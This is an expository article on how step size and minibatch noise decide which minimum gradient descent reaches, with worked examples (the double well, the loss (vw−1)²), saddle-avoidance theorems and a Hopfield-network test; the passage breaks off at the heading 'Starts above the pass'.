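# Basins of attraction in gradient descent: how step size and noise decide which minimum is reached

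## Losses, gradients, step sizes and noise

Gradient descent is a method for finding a low point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed it in 1847, and most neural networks now learn through some variant of it. Many functions have more than one low point, and the one the method reaches depends on where it starts, how far it moves at each step and any randomness in the steps. The starting points that lead to a given low point make up its basin of attraction.

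### The loss and its landscape

In machine learning the function is a loss, f(θ), a single number that measures how badly a model fits its data. The parameter vector θ lists the model's d adjustable numbers, which in a neural network are the weights. The loss is usually an average over n data points,

f(θ) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(θ),

where fᵢ(θ) is the model's error on data point i. Training tries to make f small.

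A loss with two parameters can be pictured as a landscape, where θ is a position on the map and f(θ) is the height of the ground there. In a simple example, two hollows lie side by side, separated by a ridge that dips in the middle. The bottom of each hollow is a local minimum, because no nearby point is lower. If one of them is the lowest point on the whole map, it is also the global minimum. The dip in the ridge is a saddle, because the ground falls from it towards both hollows and rises from it along the ridge. It is also the pass, where crossing between the hollows takes the least climbing. The barrier is the climb from a minimum up to the pass.

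The gradient ∇f(θ) is the vector of the d partial derivatives of the loss. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length is the slope in that direction. The gradient is zero at minima, saddles and maxima, so telling them apart takes second derivatives. The Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of these second derivatives, and its eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss along d perpendicular directions. The loss curves upwards along a direction with a positive eigenvalue and downwards along one with a negative eigenvalue. A minimum has no negative eigenvalues, while a typical saddle has eigenvalues of both signs. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Around a sharp minimum, the loss rises steeply on both sides along at least one direction.

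Sutherland's lecture notes *Optimization* (2025) give an example that can be worked out by hand. A model has two weights, v and w, and multiplies its input by both. The only data point has input 1 and target 1, so the squared loss is (vw − 1)². The minima are the points where vw = 1, which form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The gradient is also zero at the origin, where the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the origin is a saddle. Any continuous route between the two curves must cross a point where one weight is zero and the loss is 1, so the barrier between them is 1.

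All the minima in this example fit the data perfectly, but they differ in sharpness. The sharpness is 2(v² + w²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and 8.5 at (2, ½), and it grows without limit further along the curve.

Other losses have plainly bad minima. Sutherland takes a network with a single weight w whose output is wx when wx is positive and zero otherwise. On the same data point, the loss is (w − 1)² for positive w and 1 for every negative w. Each negative w is therefore a local minimum, though not a strict one. The gradient there is zero, so a method that follows the gradient never moves and cannot reach the global minimum at w = 1.

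### The update rule and the continuous path behind it

Gradient descent starts from some θ(0) and repeats the update

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η∇f(θ(k)).

The vector θ(k) is the iterate after k steps, and the positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. Sutherland points out that the name "step size" is a little misleading, because the distance moved is η times the length of the gradient. With a fixed η, the iterate moves far where the loss is steep and slows down as the loss flattens near a minimum.

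The update is an approximation to a smooth path. Gradient flow is the path θ(t) that always heads straight downhill, at a speed equal to the slope:

dθ/dt = −∇f(θ).

Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for such an equation, replaces the derivative with the average rate of change over a short time η. This gives (θ(t+η) − θ(t))/η = −∇f(θ(t)), and multiplying by η gives the gradient descent update. One step of gradient descent is therefore one Euler step of length η, and k steps cover a time of kη. According to *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (2025), this link is the main motivation for studying gradient flows.

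Over a fixed span of time, Euler's method converges to the flow as η goes to zero, with an error proportional to η. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) uses this standard estimate to show that gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients, also follows a gradient flow when its steps are small.

A one-parameter bowl, f(θ) = θ²/2, shows the size of the error. Starting from θ = 1, the flow reaches e⁻¹ ≈ 0.3679 at time 1. Ten steps with η = 0.1 end at 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.3487, and a hundred steps with η = 0.01 end at 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3660. Cutting the step size to a tenth therefore cuts the error to about a tenth, from 0.019 to 0.002. The estimate holds only for a fixed span of time, but reaching a minimum takes unlimited time, so closeness at time 1 does not by itself prove that both paths end in the same place.

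### When every step lowers the loss

The flow always goes downhill. Gradient descent may not, because the slope can change in the course of a step, and a long step can land on higher ground across the hollow. How fast the slope changes is a matter of curvature. Let L be a bound on curvature, meaning that no eigenvalue of the Hessian is larger than L in absolute value at any θ. Then the loss falls at every step as long as η is below 2/L and the gradient is not zero. This is the descent lemma, and its proof takes three lines. Write θ⁺ = θ − η∇f(θ) for the next iterate. Then

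f(θ⁺) ≤ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·(θ⁺ − θ) + (L/2)‖θ⁺ − θ‖²

f(θ⁺) ≤ f(θ) − η‖∇f(θ)‖² + (Lη²/2)‖∇f(θ)‖²

f(θ⁺) ≤ f(θ) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(θ)‖².

The first line is a Taylor expansion, with L bounding the second-order term. The next line substitutes −η∇f(θ) for θ⁺ − θ, and the last collects terms. When η is between 0 and 2/L, the bracket is positive, so the loss decreases. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, state the lemma for η up to 1/L, where the bracket is at least one half, so each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇f(θ)‖².

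The bowl f(θ) = aθ²/2 shows why the limit 2/L cannot be raised in general. Its curvature is a everywhere, so each update multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. If η is below 1/a, the iterate approaches the bottom from one side. Between 1/a and 2/a, it switches sides at every step but still approaches the bottom. At exactly 2/a, it alternates between two points of equal height, and beyond 2/a it moves further out each time. The same condition also limits curvature for a given η. The critical sharpness is 2/η, called the stability threshold.

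If the loss also has a lower bound, it cannot keep dropping by a fixed amount, so the gradient must shrink to zero. The iterate may still approach a saddle instead of a minimum. Sutherland cites a proof that this almost never happens, and another that escaping saddles can take exponentially long. The iterate may also drift off to infinity while the loss levels out, as happens in logistic regression when a straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly. The lemma also doesn't determine which minimum the iterate approaches, because it only bounds the loss at the end of a step, and points with lower loss may lie on either side of a ridge.

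Neural network losses often have no single L that holds for all θ. For example, the sharpness of the loss (vw − 1)² grows without limit. But the proof doesn't need a global bound because, as Sutherland observes, it uses only the curvature along the straight segment from one iterate to the next. That segment can cross a point sharper than either end, so checking the Hessian only at the iterates is not quite enough.

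Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, mention that the sharpness bound can also be relaxed to cover only points whose loss is no higher than at the start. This works when those points lie in a bounded region. It does not help with (vw − 1)², because its curves of minima extend to infinity and get sharper without limit.

### Minibatch noise

Computing the full gradient means going through all n data points for a single step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random sample instead. At each step it draws a minibatch B of b data points and averages their gradients:

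g(θ) = (1/b) Σ ∇fᵢ(θ), summed over i in B.

The update becomes

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − ηg(θ(k)) = θ(k) − η(∇f(θ(k)) + ξ(k)),

where the minibatch noise ξ(k) is the difference between the gradient on the sample and the gradient on all the data.

This noise averages to zero because every data point has the same chance of entering the sample. Suppose a model has one parameter and two data points, whose slopes at the current θ are 3 and −1. The full gradient is 1. A minibatch of one point gives either 3 or −1 with equal probability, so the noise is +2 or −2. The average step is correct, but half the time the step goes uphill. The descent lemma therefore does not hold for single steps of SGD, and Bandeira and colleagues warn that such a step may fail to lower the loss however small η is.

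The variance of the noise falls as the batch grows. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write the noise covariance for batch size b as G(θ)/b, where G(θ) is the covariance of the gradient across single data points. Going from a batch of 32 to one of 128 cuts the variance to a quarter and halves the typical size of the noise. This formula applies when each step uses fresh samples. Sampling without repeats from a fixed dataset of n points multiplies the covariance by 1 − b/n, which brings the noise to zero when the batch is the whole dataset. G(θ) varies with position and direction, so minibatch noise can be strong along some directions and weak along others. Much of the theory replaces minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, which is simpler to analyse.

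The step size affects how much noise accumulates. Each step adds a random displacement with covariance η²G/b, and a unit of time contains 1/η steps, so the total covariance over that unit is roughly ηG/b. Step size and batch size therefore affect the accumulated noise through the ratio η/b, which the literature often calls a temperature by analogy with heat shaking a particle. A smaller η brings SGD closer to gradient flow by reducing both the Euler error and the accumulated noise. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman prove that, with the batch size fixed, the path of SGD converges to gradient flow as η goes to zero, with fluctuations around it of order √(η/b). As with Euler's method, the result covers a fixed span of time. Over a much longer run, a rare series of random displacements in the same direction can still carry the iterate over a barrier.

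### The double well and the question

The simplest loss with two separate minima is the double well,

f(u) = (u² − 1)²/4,

which has a single parameter u. Its slope is u³ − u, which is zero at −1, 0 and +1. The points −1 and +1 are minima with loss 0, and between them the curve rises to a top at 0, where the loss is 1/4. The barrier is therefore 1/4 from either side.

Chen and Bruna study the wider family (x² − μ)²/4, which includes the double well as the case μ = 1. They interpret it as a small factorization problem, finding a number whose square is μ. The double well is also a slice of the two-weight example. Setting v = w = u in (vw − 1)² gives four times the double well, and the saddle at the origin becomes the local maximum at 0. Later sections use the double well as their worked example.

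Which minimum does gradient descent reach, given a starting point, a step size and a noise level? If only the starting point mattered, a map of the loss landscape would be enough to answer. Course notes from the University of Toronto illustrate that case with two runs of gradient descent that start at different points on one curve and end in different minima, only one of them global. The question also matters when all the minima have the same loss. Chen and Bruna stress that a network with more parameters than its data require has a continuum of global minima, and that these can perform very differently on new data.

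Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) argued in *Efficient Backprop* that noise can help stochastic training, because random variation in the updates can move the weights out of one basin and into another that may be deeper. Genevieve Orr, one of the co-authors, had already studied the timing of such jumps with Leen. Their paper, *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning*, treated the weights as random variables and examined what they called "basin hopping times".

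Noise makes these escapes possible, but they can be extremely slow. Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, cite a proof that SGD with a small fixed step size η needs a time exponential in 1/η to reach the global minimum when a barrier stands in the way. For losses that split into independent blocks of a few parameters each, they themselves prove that, with Gaussian noise and under some further conditions, starting with large steps and gradually shrinking them takes exponentially fewer gradient evaluations than using any one small step size throughout.

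## What a basin of attraction is

Which starting points belong to a minimum's basin of attraction depends on the rule of motion. Under gradient flow, the basin of a minimum θ* is

B(θ*) = {θ(0) : θ(t) → θ* as t → ∞}.

In the double well, the slope u³ − u is negative between 0 and 1 and positive above 1, so the flow moves every positive starting point towards +1. By symmetry, it moves every negative starting point towards −1. A starting point at exactly 0 stays there. The two basins are therefore the positive and negative numbers, and 0 is the boundary between them.

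Under gradient flow, a basin is always in one piece. Every point on a path to θ* also leads to θ*, so the path stays in the basin all the way from its start to the minimum.

### A fixed step gives a different set

For gradient descent with a fixed step size η, the iterates take the place of the path:

B_η(θ*) = {θ(0) : θ(k) → θ* as k → ∞}.

In the double well, the slope at u = 3.4 is about 35.9, so with η = 0.1 the first step from there covers 3.59 and lands at −0.19. The iterate then moves to −1, although the flow from 3.4 ends at +1. A start at √11 ≈ 3.32 lands exactly on 0 and stays there. A start at 5 lands at −7 and then moves further out at every step. The basin of −1 therefore has a separate piece on the far side of +1, and a range of starts belongs to neither basin. With η = 0.01, the start at 3.4 moves to 3.04 and goes on to +1, as it does under the flow.

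Gradient flow has no step size and no random samples, so its basins depend only on the loss. Doubling the loss makes the flow run twice as fast along the same paths, so the basins don't change. For gradient descent, doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the step size η, so it can change which basin a starting point belongs to. With minibatch noise, a starting point has only a probability of reaching each minimum. The flow's basins are a fixed reference for comparing all these cases. A valley is the gradient-flow basin of a minimum or of a connected set of minima.

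The basins depend on the choice of parameters. Measuring one parameter in different units changes the direction of steepest descent, so the boundaries between basins can shift, although the minima and saddles stay at corresponding points.

### Definitions in the literature

Authors define basins differently, which affects what their theorems prove. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, fix the step size η and use the set B_η. They use the term "basin" for every point with zero gradient, including saddles, and note that in dynamical systems theory it often applies only to attractors.

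Liang and Montúfar's main example shows how much B_η can differ from a valley. The loss is (u·v − y)²/2, where u and v are vectors of weights and y is a target number. At a minimum the sharpness is ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², which is at least 2|y|. If η|y| is greater than 1, the sharpness of every minimum is above the stability threshold 2/η. They show that gradient descent then converges to a minimum only from a set of starting points of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a line in the plane. The valleys of the same loss fill almost all of the space whenever y is not zero.

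Traonmilin and Aujol (2018), in *The basins of attraction of the global minimizers*, study how to locate point sources, such as stars in an image, from a limited number of measurements. They call a set Λ a basin if it contains a point θ* and, for at least one step size, gradient descent converges to θ* from every point in Λ. The same θ* can have many basins, since any subset of Λ that contains θ* is also a basin. The definition suits their goal of finding an explicit region from which gradient descent converges to θ* with a suitable step size.

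The same researchers and a third author later changed both conditions in *The basins of attraction of the global minimizers of non-convex inverse problems* (Traonmilin, Aujol and Leclaire, 2022). They require a bound τ₀ such that the loss converges to its value at θ* whenever the method starts in Λ and uses a step size up to τ₀. The iterates may end somewhere other than θ*, because the goal is to recover the signal, and many different parameter vectors can describe the same signal.

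That definition does not determine which minimum gradient descent reaches. Both minima of the double well have loss 0. Let Λ contain all points between 0.1 and 2 and all points between −2 and −0.1. With any step size up to 0.1, the loss converges to 0 from everywhere in Λ. Λ is therefore a basin of +1 under this definition, even though gradient descent converges to −1 from half of its points.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, go back to defining basins by the gradient flow. They study SGD with a constant step size, whose iterates keep moving and never converge, so they need basins that do not depend on the noisy method. They assign basins to whole sets of minima. They assume that the points with zero gradient form a finite number of separate pieces, and that any two points in the same piece are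 joined by a smooth path within it. A starting point belongs to the basin of the piece that attracts it under the flow.

### When the flow settles at a point

These definitions assume that each path converges to a point. Along the flow, df/dt = −‖∇f‖², so the loss never rises. If the path stays in a bounded region, it approaches the set of points with zero gradient, but it could still drift along that set forever without converging to any one point.

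For analytic losses this cannot happen. A function is analytic if it agrees with its Taylor series near every point. Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved in the early 1980s that every bounded gradient flow path of an analytic loss converges to a single point. His proof relies on an inequality that holds near any point z with zero gradient:

‖∇f(θ)‖ ≥ c|f(θ) − f(z)|^ρ, with c > 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

The gradient may vanish at z, but it cannot become small too quickly compared with the remaining loss. Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, give the argument in a few lines. Set f(z) = 0 and let s be the distance travelled along the path. The loss falls at rate ‖∇f‖ per unit of distance, so while the loss is positive,

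df/ds = −‖∇f‖ ≤ −cf^ρ, and therefore d(f^(1−ρ))/ds ≤ −c(1 − ρ).

The quantity f^(1−ρ) drops by at least c(1 − ρ) per unit of distance and cannot go below zero, so the remaining path is at most f^(1−ρ)/(c(1 − ρ)) long. Because this length is finite, the path converges to a single point. For the flat-bottomed loss θ⁴, the gradient has size 4|θ|³ = 4f^(3/4), so c = 4 and ρ = 3/4. The bound is then f^(1/4) = |θ|, which is exactly the distance to the minimum.

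*Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions* (Absil, Mahony and Andrews, 2005) extended the result from the flow to discrete methods that lower the loss enough at each step. *Gradient Flow in Morse and Analytic Settings* (2023) covers a further class of losses, the generalized Morse–Bott functions, whose points of zero gradient form smooth curves or surfaces. Losses built from polynomials, exponentials and the tanh function are analytic. The loss of Sutherland's one-weight network is not analytic because the network has a kink at w = 0, and the same is true of most networks with units of that type.

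Smoothness alone is not enough. Lerman, in *Gradient Flow of the Norm Squared of a Moment Map*, reproduces an explicit counterexample by Absil, Mahony and Andrews, a loss on the plane in polar coordinates r and φ. Outside the unit circle the loss is 0, and inside it is

f(r, φ) = e^(−1/(1−r²)) [1 − k(r) sin(φ − 1/(1−r²))], with k(r) = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1−r²)⁴).

*Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture* (2024) uses the common name "Mexican hat" for functions of this kind. One path of the flow follows the spiral φ = 1/(1 − r²) as r rises towards 1. It has made about 8 turns when r reaches 0.99 and about 80 when r reaches 0.999, and the number grows without limit. The loss on the path tends to 0, but the path keeps returning close to every point of the circle.

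This spiral's distance to the set of minima tends to zero, but the spiral doesn't converge to any one minimum, so its starting point is in no minimum's basin. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2025) defines the stable set of a set C as the starting points whose paths' distance to C tends to zero, and the strong stable set as those whose paths converge to one point of C. The two are the same when C is an isolated point of zero gradient. The counterexample matters little in practice, because the loss on the spiral is already about 10⁻²² when r is 0.99.

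Absil and Kurdyka found a stranger failure for smooth losses: a minimum that does not hold nearby starts. Their loss is

f(x, y) = e^(−1/y²) (y² + 1 + sin(1/y²)) / (1 + x²),

with f = 0 where y = 0. It is never negative, so the origin is a minimum. But the sine term creates infinitely many ripples along y, and they crowd together near y = 0. A path that starts close to the origin, with x and y positive, cannot descend past the next ripple. Meanwhile the loss still falls as x grows, so the path runs off to infinity. They also give a smooth loss in one variable with a point that is not a minimum but still holds nearby starts, because tiny minima crowd around it and trap every path.

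For analytic losses, Absil and Kurdyka prove that neither failure can occur. Paths that start close enough to a point stay close to it if and only if the point is a local minimum. If the minimum is strict, meaning that the loss is higher at every other nearby point, the paths also converge to it. A strict minimum of an analytic loss therefore has a basin with positive volume.

### Why valleys fill almost all of the space

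A path that settles at a point might settle at a saddle. The saddles that matter most are strict saddles, where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Near such a point, choose coordinates x₁, …, x_d along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. To a first approximation, the flow changes each coordinate separately:

xᵢ(t) = xᵢ(0)e^(−λᵢt).

Coordinates with positive eigenvalues shrink and those with negative eigenvalues grow, so the path reaches the saddle only if every growing coordinate starts at exactly zero. Further from the saddle, the set of starting points that lead to it curves but keeps its dimension. Achour and colleagues state that, for a saddle with no zero eigenvalues, the starting points that converge to it form a smooth disc, called the stable manifold, whose dimension is d minus the number of negative eigenvalues.

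If a saddle has one negative eigenvalue, its stable manifold has dimension d − 1 and can divide the space, as a curve divides the plane. The manifold can then form the rim between two valleys, with the saddle as the rim's lowest point. With two or more negative eigenvalues, the manifold's dimension is too low to divide the space, just as a curve cannot divide three-dimensional space.

Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, use a loss that amounts to the double well with a second parameter added:

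f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2.

The minima are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the saddle is at the origin. Paths that start on the line y = 0 stay on it and end at the saddle. All other paths end at one of the minima, so the line y = 0 is the boundary between their basins.

The loss (vw − 1)² has a tilted rim. Its flow obeys dv/dt = −2w(vw − 1) and dw/dt = −2v(vw − 1), and adding the equations gives

d(v + w)/dt = −2(vw − 1)(v + w).

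The sum v + w therefore cannot change sign. Starting points where v + w > 0 lead to the curve of positive minima, and those where v + w < 0 lead to the other curve. Starting points on the line v + w = 0 lead to the saddle at the origin.

Azizian and colleagues illustrate the same division with a version of the "three-hump camel", a standard test function of two variables. It has three minima and two saddles, and the saddles' stable manifolds divide the plane into three basins. They add that, under standard assumptions, the points outside all basins have measure zero. For an analytic loss that grows to infinity in every direction, this holds if every point of zero gradient is either a minimum or has a negative Hessian eigenvalue. A starting point drawn at random from a continuous distribution then lies in some basin with probability one.

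Non-strict saddles, where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, can attract a much larger set of starting points. The loss x³ has zero slope and zero curvature at 0, and gradient flow converges to 0 from every positive start. Musat and Boumal (2025) point out in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* that gradient descent also converges to 0 from every start between 0 and 1 when η is at most 1/3.

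Gradient descent also avoids some non-strict saddles from almost every start. Adding a third weight to the running example gives the loss (xyz − 1)²/2. All its second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the Hessian gives no information there. Achour and colleagues use the first nonzero term after the constant in the Taylor expansion, here −xyz, and study its values on a small sphere around the saddle. They prove that almost no starts converge to this saddle, or to others whose leading term meets certain conditions. They conjecture that one of these conditions is unnecessary. If they are right, the result would cover many more saddles of linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn.

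### Saddle avoidance for gradient descent

In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved that gradient descent from a random start almost surely converges to a local minimum or diverges to minus infinity if every saddle is strict and η is below 1/L, where L bounds the curvature everywhere. Their proof required each saddle to be isolated, with no others nearby. Panageas and Piliouras removed that condition and required the curvature bound to hold only within an open convex region that the iterates never leave.

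The proof treats one step of gradient descent as a map, G(θ) = θ − η∇f(θ). If η < 1/L, the map never sends two different points to the same place. Suppose G(x) = G(y). Then ‖x − y‖ = η‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ ηL‖x − y‖, and since ηL < 1, x must equal y. The derivative of the map is I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of f, and its eigenvalues 1 − ηλ are all positive. The map therefore has a smooth inverse.

At a strict saddle, some λ is negative, so 1 − ηλ exceeds 1 and the map pushes points away in that direction. By the center-stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems, points whose iterates never leave some small ball around the saddle lie on a disc of dimension at most d − 1, which has measure zero.

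A starting point that converges to the saddle must stay in the ball after some number of steps k, so it lies in the set that k steps carry onto the disc. Because the inverse map is smooth, this set also has measure zero, and so does the union over all k. If the saddles form a line or a surface, there are infinitely many balls. Panageas and Piliouras use a lemma from topology to show that countably many of the balls cover all the saddles, and a countable union of sets of measure zero still has measure zero.

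They apply the theorem to their two-parameter double well in the region where x is between −1 and 1 and y is between −2 and 2. The curvature there is at most 11, so a step size of η = 1/12 is small enough, and the iterates stay in the region. Gradient descent that starts at a uniformly random point in this region reaches one of the two minima with probability one.

Step size matters for the inverse map. Suppose part of the loss is an exact parabola with curvature 1/η, whose centre c lies outside that part. One step takes every point in that part to c. If c is a strict saddle or a maximum, every start in that region ends there. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) discusses a published counterexample in which a set of starts with positive volume converges to a strict saddle.

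Such cases occur only for rare step sizes. At any given θ, the derivative I − ηH is not invertible for at most d values of η, at most one for each eigenvalue of the Hessian. Musat and Boumal use this kind of argument to show that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every positive η, however large, without assuming a bound on curvature. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, had already extended the small-step result to other methods, including coordinate descent, which updates one group of parameters at a time.

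Avoiding saddles does not guarantee reaching a minimum, so Panageas and Piliouras assume separately that the iterates converge. In their double-well example with η = 2, the x coordinate alternates forever between a value and its negative. These theorems also do not give the relative sizes of the basins. Panageas and Piliouras hypothesize that better minima have larger basins in cases of practical interest.

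### Flat valleys

When minima form a curve or a surface, the basin of a single minimum loses most of its meaning. For example, gradient flow on the two-weight loss (vw − 1)² satisfies v dv/dt = w dw/dt, so v² − w² stays constant along every path. A path that ends at (2, ½) must therefore start with v² − w² = 3.75, so the basin of that minimum is one branch of a hyperbola, which has measure zero. Every other minimum on the curve vw = 1 with v, w > 0 also has a basin of measure zero. Together these basins fill the region v + w > 0.

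A random start thus reaches the set of minima with probability one, but has probability zero of reaching any particular minimum chosen in advance. This is the main reason to define valleys for connected sets, as Azizian and colleagues do. *A proof of convergence for the gradient descent optimization method* (2021) proves that if the loss curves upwards in every direction leading away from a smooth set of minima, a path that starts nearby approaches the set exponentially fast under gradient flow.

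Within a flat valley, the end point of gradient flow usually varies smoothly with the starting point. Lerman proves, for a family of losses from geometry, that the end point depends continuously on the start as long as the start stays within the region attracted to one connected set. A small shift of the start then moves the final minimum only slightly, unless the shift crosses the region's boundary.

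The step size also affects where gradient descent ends. In the two-weight example, each step multiplies v² − w² by 1 − 4η²(vw − 1)². Gradient flow from about (1.94, 0) ends at (2, ½), but the first gradient descent step from the same point with η = 0.1 reduces v² − w² by 4%. Gradient descent therefore ends in the same valley as the flow, but at a slightly different minimum.

### Other uses of the word

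"Basin" can also mean a connected region where the loss is below some level c. Depending on c, this region may be a small part of one valley or include several. In the double well with c = 0.1, the region around +1 runs from about 0.61 to 1.28 and lies entirely inside the valley. No path leaves it, because the flow cannot raise the loss. If c is above 1/4, the region contains both minima and the rim between them.

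In optimization, "basin" sometimes means a region around a minimum where the loss is convex, meaning that its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. The double well is convex for u above 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, so a start at 0.3 is outside this region but still in the valley of +1. Traonmilin and Aujol use convex regions to find their explicit basins. They show that if η is below 1/L and the iterates stay in the region, gradient descent converges to a minimum there. The second condition is necessary because a path can leave a long, narrow convex region through the side.

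Researchers often say two trained neural networks are in the same basin if the loss stays low on the straight line between them. They usually measure this with the interpolation barrier, which is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the value interpolated from the losses at its ends. This test can assign two points to different basins even when they share a valley. For example, the minima (2, ½) and (½, 2) of the two-weight loss lie on the same curve of minima, but the loss at their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) is about 0.32.

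The test also fails to sort networks into separate groups. The interpolation barrier is about 0.016 both between (2, ½) and (1, 1) and between (1, 1) and (½, 2). With a tolerance of 0.02, (1, 1) shares a basin with each of the other two points, but (2, ½) and (½, 2) do not share a basin with each other. Valleys never overlap like this, because each path of the flow has only one destination.

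## Why small steps keep an iterate in its starting valley

When η is below 2/L, the descent lemma guarantees that each step lowers the loss, but a lower loss alone does not rule out landing in a different valley. For any start below the pass, the same limit on η does rule this out, because the loss never exceeds its current value anywhere on the straight line from one iterate to the next. Starts above the pass need a different argument and often a smaller step.

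### Starts below the pass

The set of points where the loss is below a level c, called a sublevel set, can consist of several separate pieces. Let U be a piece that is bounded and contains only one point of zero gradient, θ*. In the landscape picture, U is the surface of a lake that fills one hollow without reaching the pass. *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* (Villatoro, 2026) calls such a piece an energy cell. The "escape energy" is the highest level up to which the cell contains no other point of zero gradient, normally the height of the pass.

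The loss equals c on the edge of U and is lower inside, so it reaches its lowest value at a point inside U, and the gradient is zero at that point. The only point in U with zero gradient is θ*, so θ* must be a minimum.

Now take an iterate θ in U and follow the segment to the next iterate. Its points are y(s) = θ − sη∇f(θ), with s running from 0 to 1. Each y(s) is where gradient descent would land with the smaller step size sη, so the descent lemma gives

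f(y(s)) ≤ f(θ) − sη(1 − sηL/2)‖∇f(θ)‖².

If η is below 2/L, the bracket is positive for every s, so the loss on the segment never exceeds f(θ), which is below c. The segment therefore stays inside the sublevel set, where no path leads from U to another piece. The next iterate is thus in U, and by the same argument so are all later ones.

The iterates also converge to θ*. The loss in U cannot fall below f(θ*), so by the descent lemma the gradients shrink to zero. Because U is bounded, the iterates have at least one limit point. Every limit point has zero gradient and lies in U, so it is θ*. Gradient flow also stays in U because it never raises the loss. The whole cell therefore belongs both to the valley of θ* and to the gradient descent basin B_η(θ*), for every η below 2/L.

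Villatoro describes this segment argument as folklore. L only has to limit the curvature within the cell, because the segment would have to reach a point with loss c before leaving U, and up to that point it lies inside U. L also only has to limit upward curvature, because downward curvature makes the loss fall faster along the segment. In the double well, any η below 0.4 is small enough for every start between 0 and √2.

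The barrier gives a rough size for the cell. Near a minimum θ*, the loss is at most f(θ*) + (L/2)‖θ − θ*‖². If the barrier has height b, every point closer to θ* than √(2b/L) has a lower loss than the pass and lies in the cell.

If the cell contains a connected set of minima instead of a single minimum, the same argument shows that the iterate approaches the set. For losses of the form ‖Ψ(θ)‖², where Ψ has fewer components than θ, Chen (2020) proves in *Solution Manifold and Its Statistical Applications* that, under smoothness conditions, gradient descent with a good starting point and a small enough step converges to a single point in the set. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

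### Falling loss alone is not enough

A method can lower the loss at every step and still change valleys. Implicit Euler, a relative of gradient descent, uses the gradient at the end of the step instead of the beginning:

θ⁺ = θ − η∇f(θ⁺).

With a large η this equation can have several solutions. One choice is the θ⁺ that minimizes f(θ⁺) + ‖θ⁺ − θ‖²/(2η). The loss then never rises, whatever the step size, because staying at θ is always an option. But the search for θ⁺ covers the whole space, including other valleys.

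Villatoro proves that this version leaves the cell of a minimum θ* once η exceeds ‖θ_g − θ‖²/(2Δ). Here θ_g is a global minimum, and Δ is how much lower its loss is than the loss at θ*. In a one-dimensional example with minima near 1 and −1.3, the formula predicts a jump from 0.8 for every η above 6.40, and the computed jumps began at 5.36. Gradient descent with η below 2/L cannot jump like this because the loss stays below its starting value along the whole step.

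Dimitri Bertsekas's "capture theorem" applies to a broader class of descent methods. It assumes that the loss never rises from one iterate to the next, that every limit point has zero gradient, and that the length of each step is at most a fixed multiple of the gradient's norm. Near an isolated minimum the gradient is small, so the steps are too short to reach another valley. Once an iterate comes close enough, it stays close and converges to that minimum. Nonlinear programming slides from MIT OpenCourseWare present the theorem with a warning that even convergence to a single limit may be hard to guarantee. Unlike the cell argument, which gives a region that extends up to the pass, the theorem does not specify the size of the region of capture.

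Convergence theorems based on Łojasiewicz's inequality, such as the one in Purdue University's *Proof of KL Convergence (Smooth Case)*, guarantee a single limit point but do not identify which one. The cell argument identifies the limit point without needing the inequality.

### A test on Hopfield networks

Villatoro applies the cell argument to modern Hopfield networks. These store patterns as vectors ξ₁, …, ξ_N and recover one of them from a corrupted copy x by moving downhill on the energy

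E(x) = ‖x‖²/2 − (1/β) log Σ exp(β ξᵢ·x).

The constant β controls how sharply the network separates the patterns. One gradient descent step with η = 1 is the attention update used in transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

The downward curvature of E can become very strong as β grows, but its upward curvature never exceeds 1. So L = 1 works for every β and every set of patterns, and every cell is safe for all step sizes below 2. Villatoro proves that the same cells also lie in the basins of implicit Euler if the step size is small enough that the equation for each step has only one solution.

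Villatoro then compared the basins of a two-dimensional network with three stored patterns, using a grid of 301 × 301 starting points. Accurate numerical integration gave the point where gradient flow ends from each start.

| Step size η | Starts with a different destination from the flow | Median distance of those starts from the rim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0033% | 0.003 |
| 1.0 | 0.011% | 0.007 |
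| 1.5 | 0.53% | 0.033 |
| 1.9 | 13.5% | 1.19 |

Across the four step sizes there were 12,727 disagreements, and none lay inside the cell of the minimum that the flow reached. The theorem guarantees this, so this result mainly checks the computation. Above the pass, where the theorem gives no guarantee, the table shows that disagreements stay close to the rim up to η = 1.5. At 1.9, just under the limit, they extend deep into the valleys.

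### Starts above the pass

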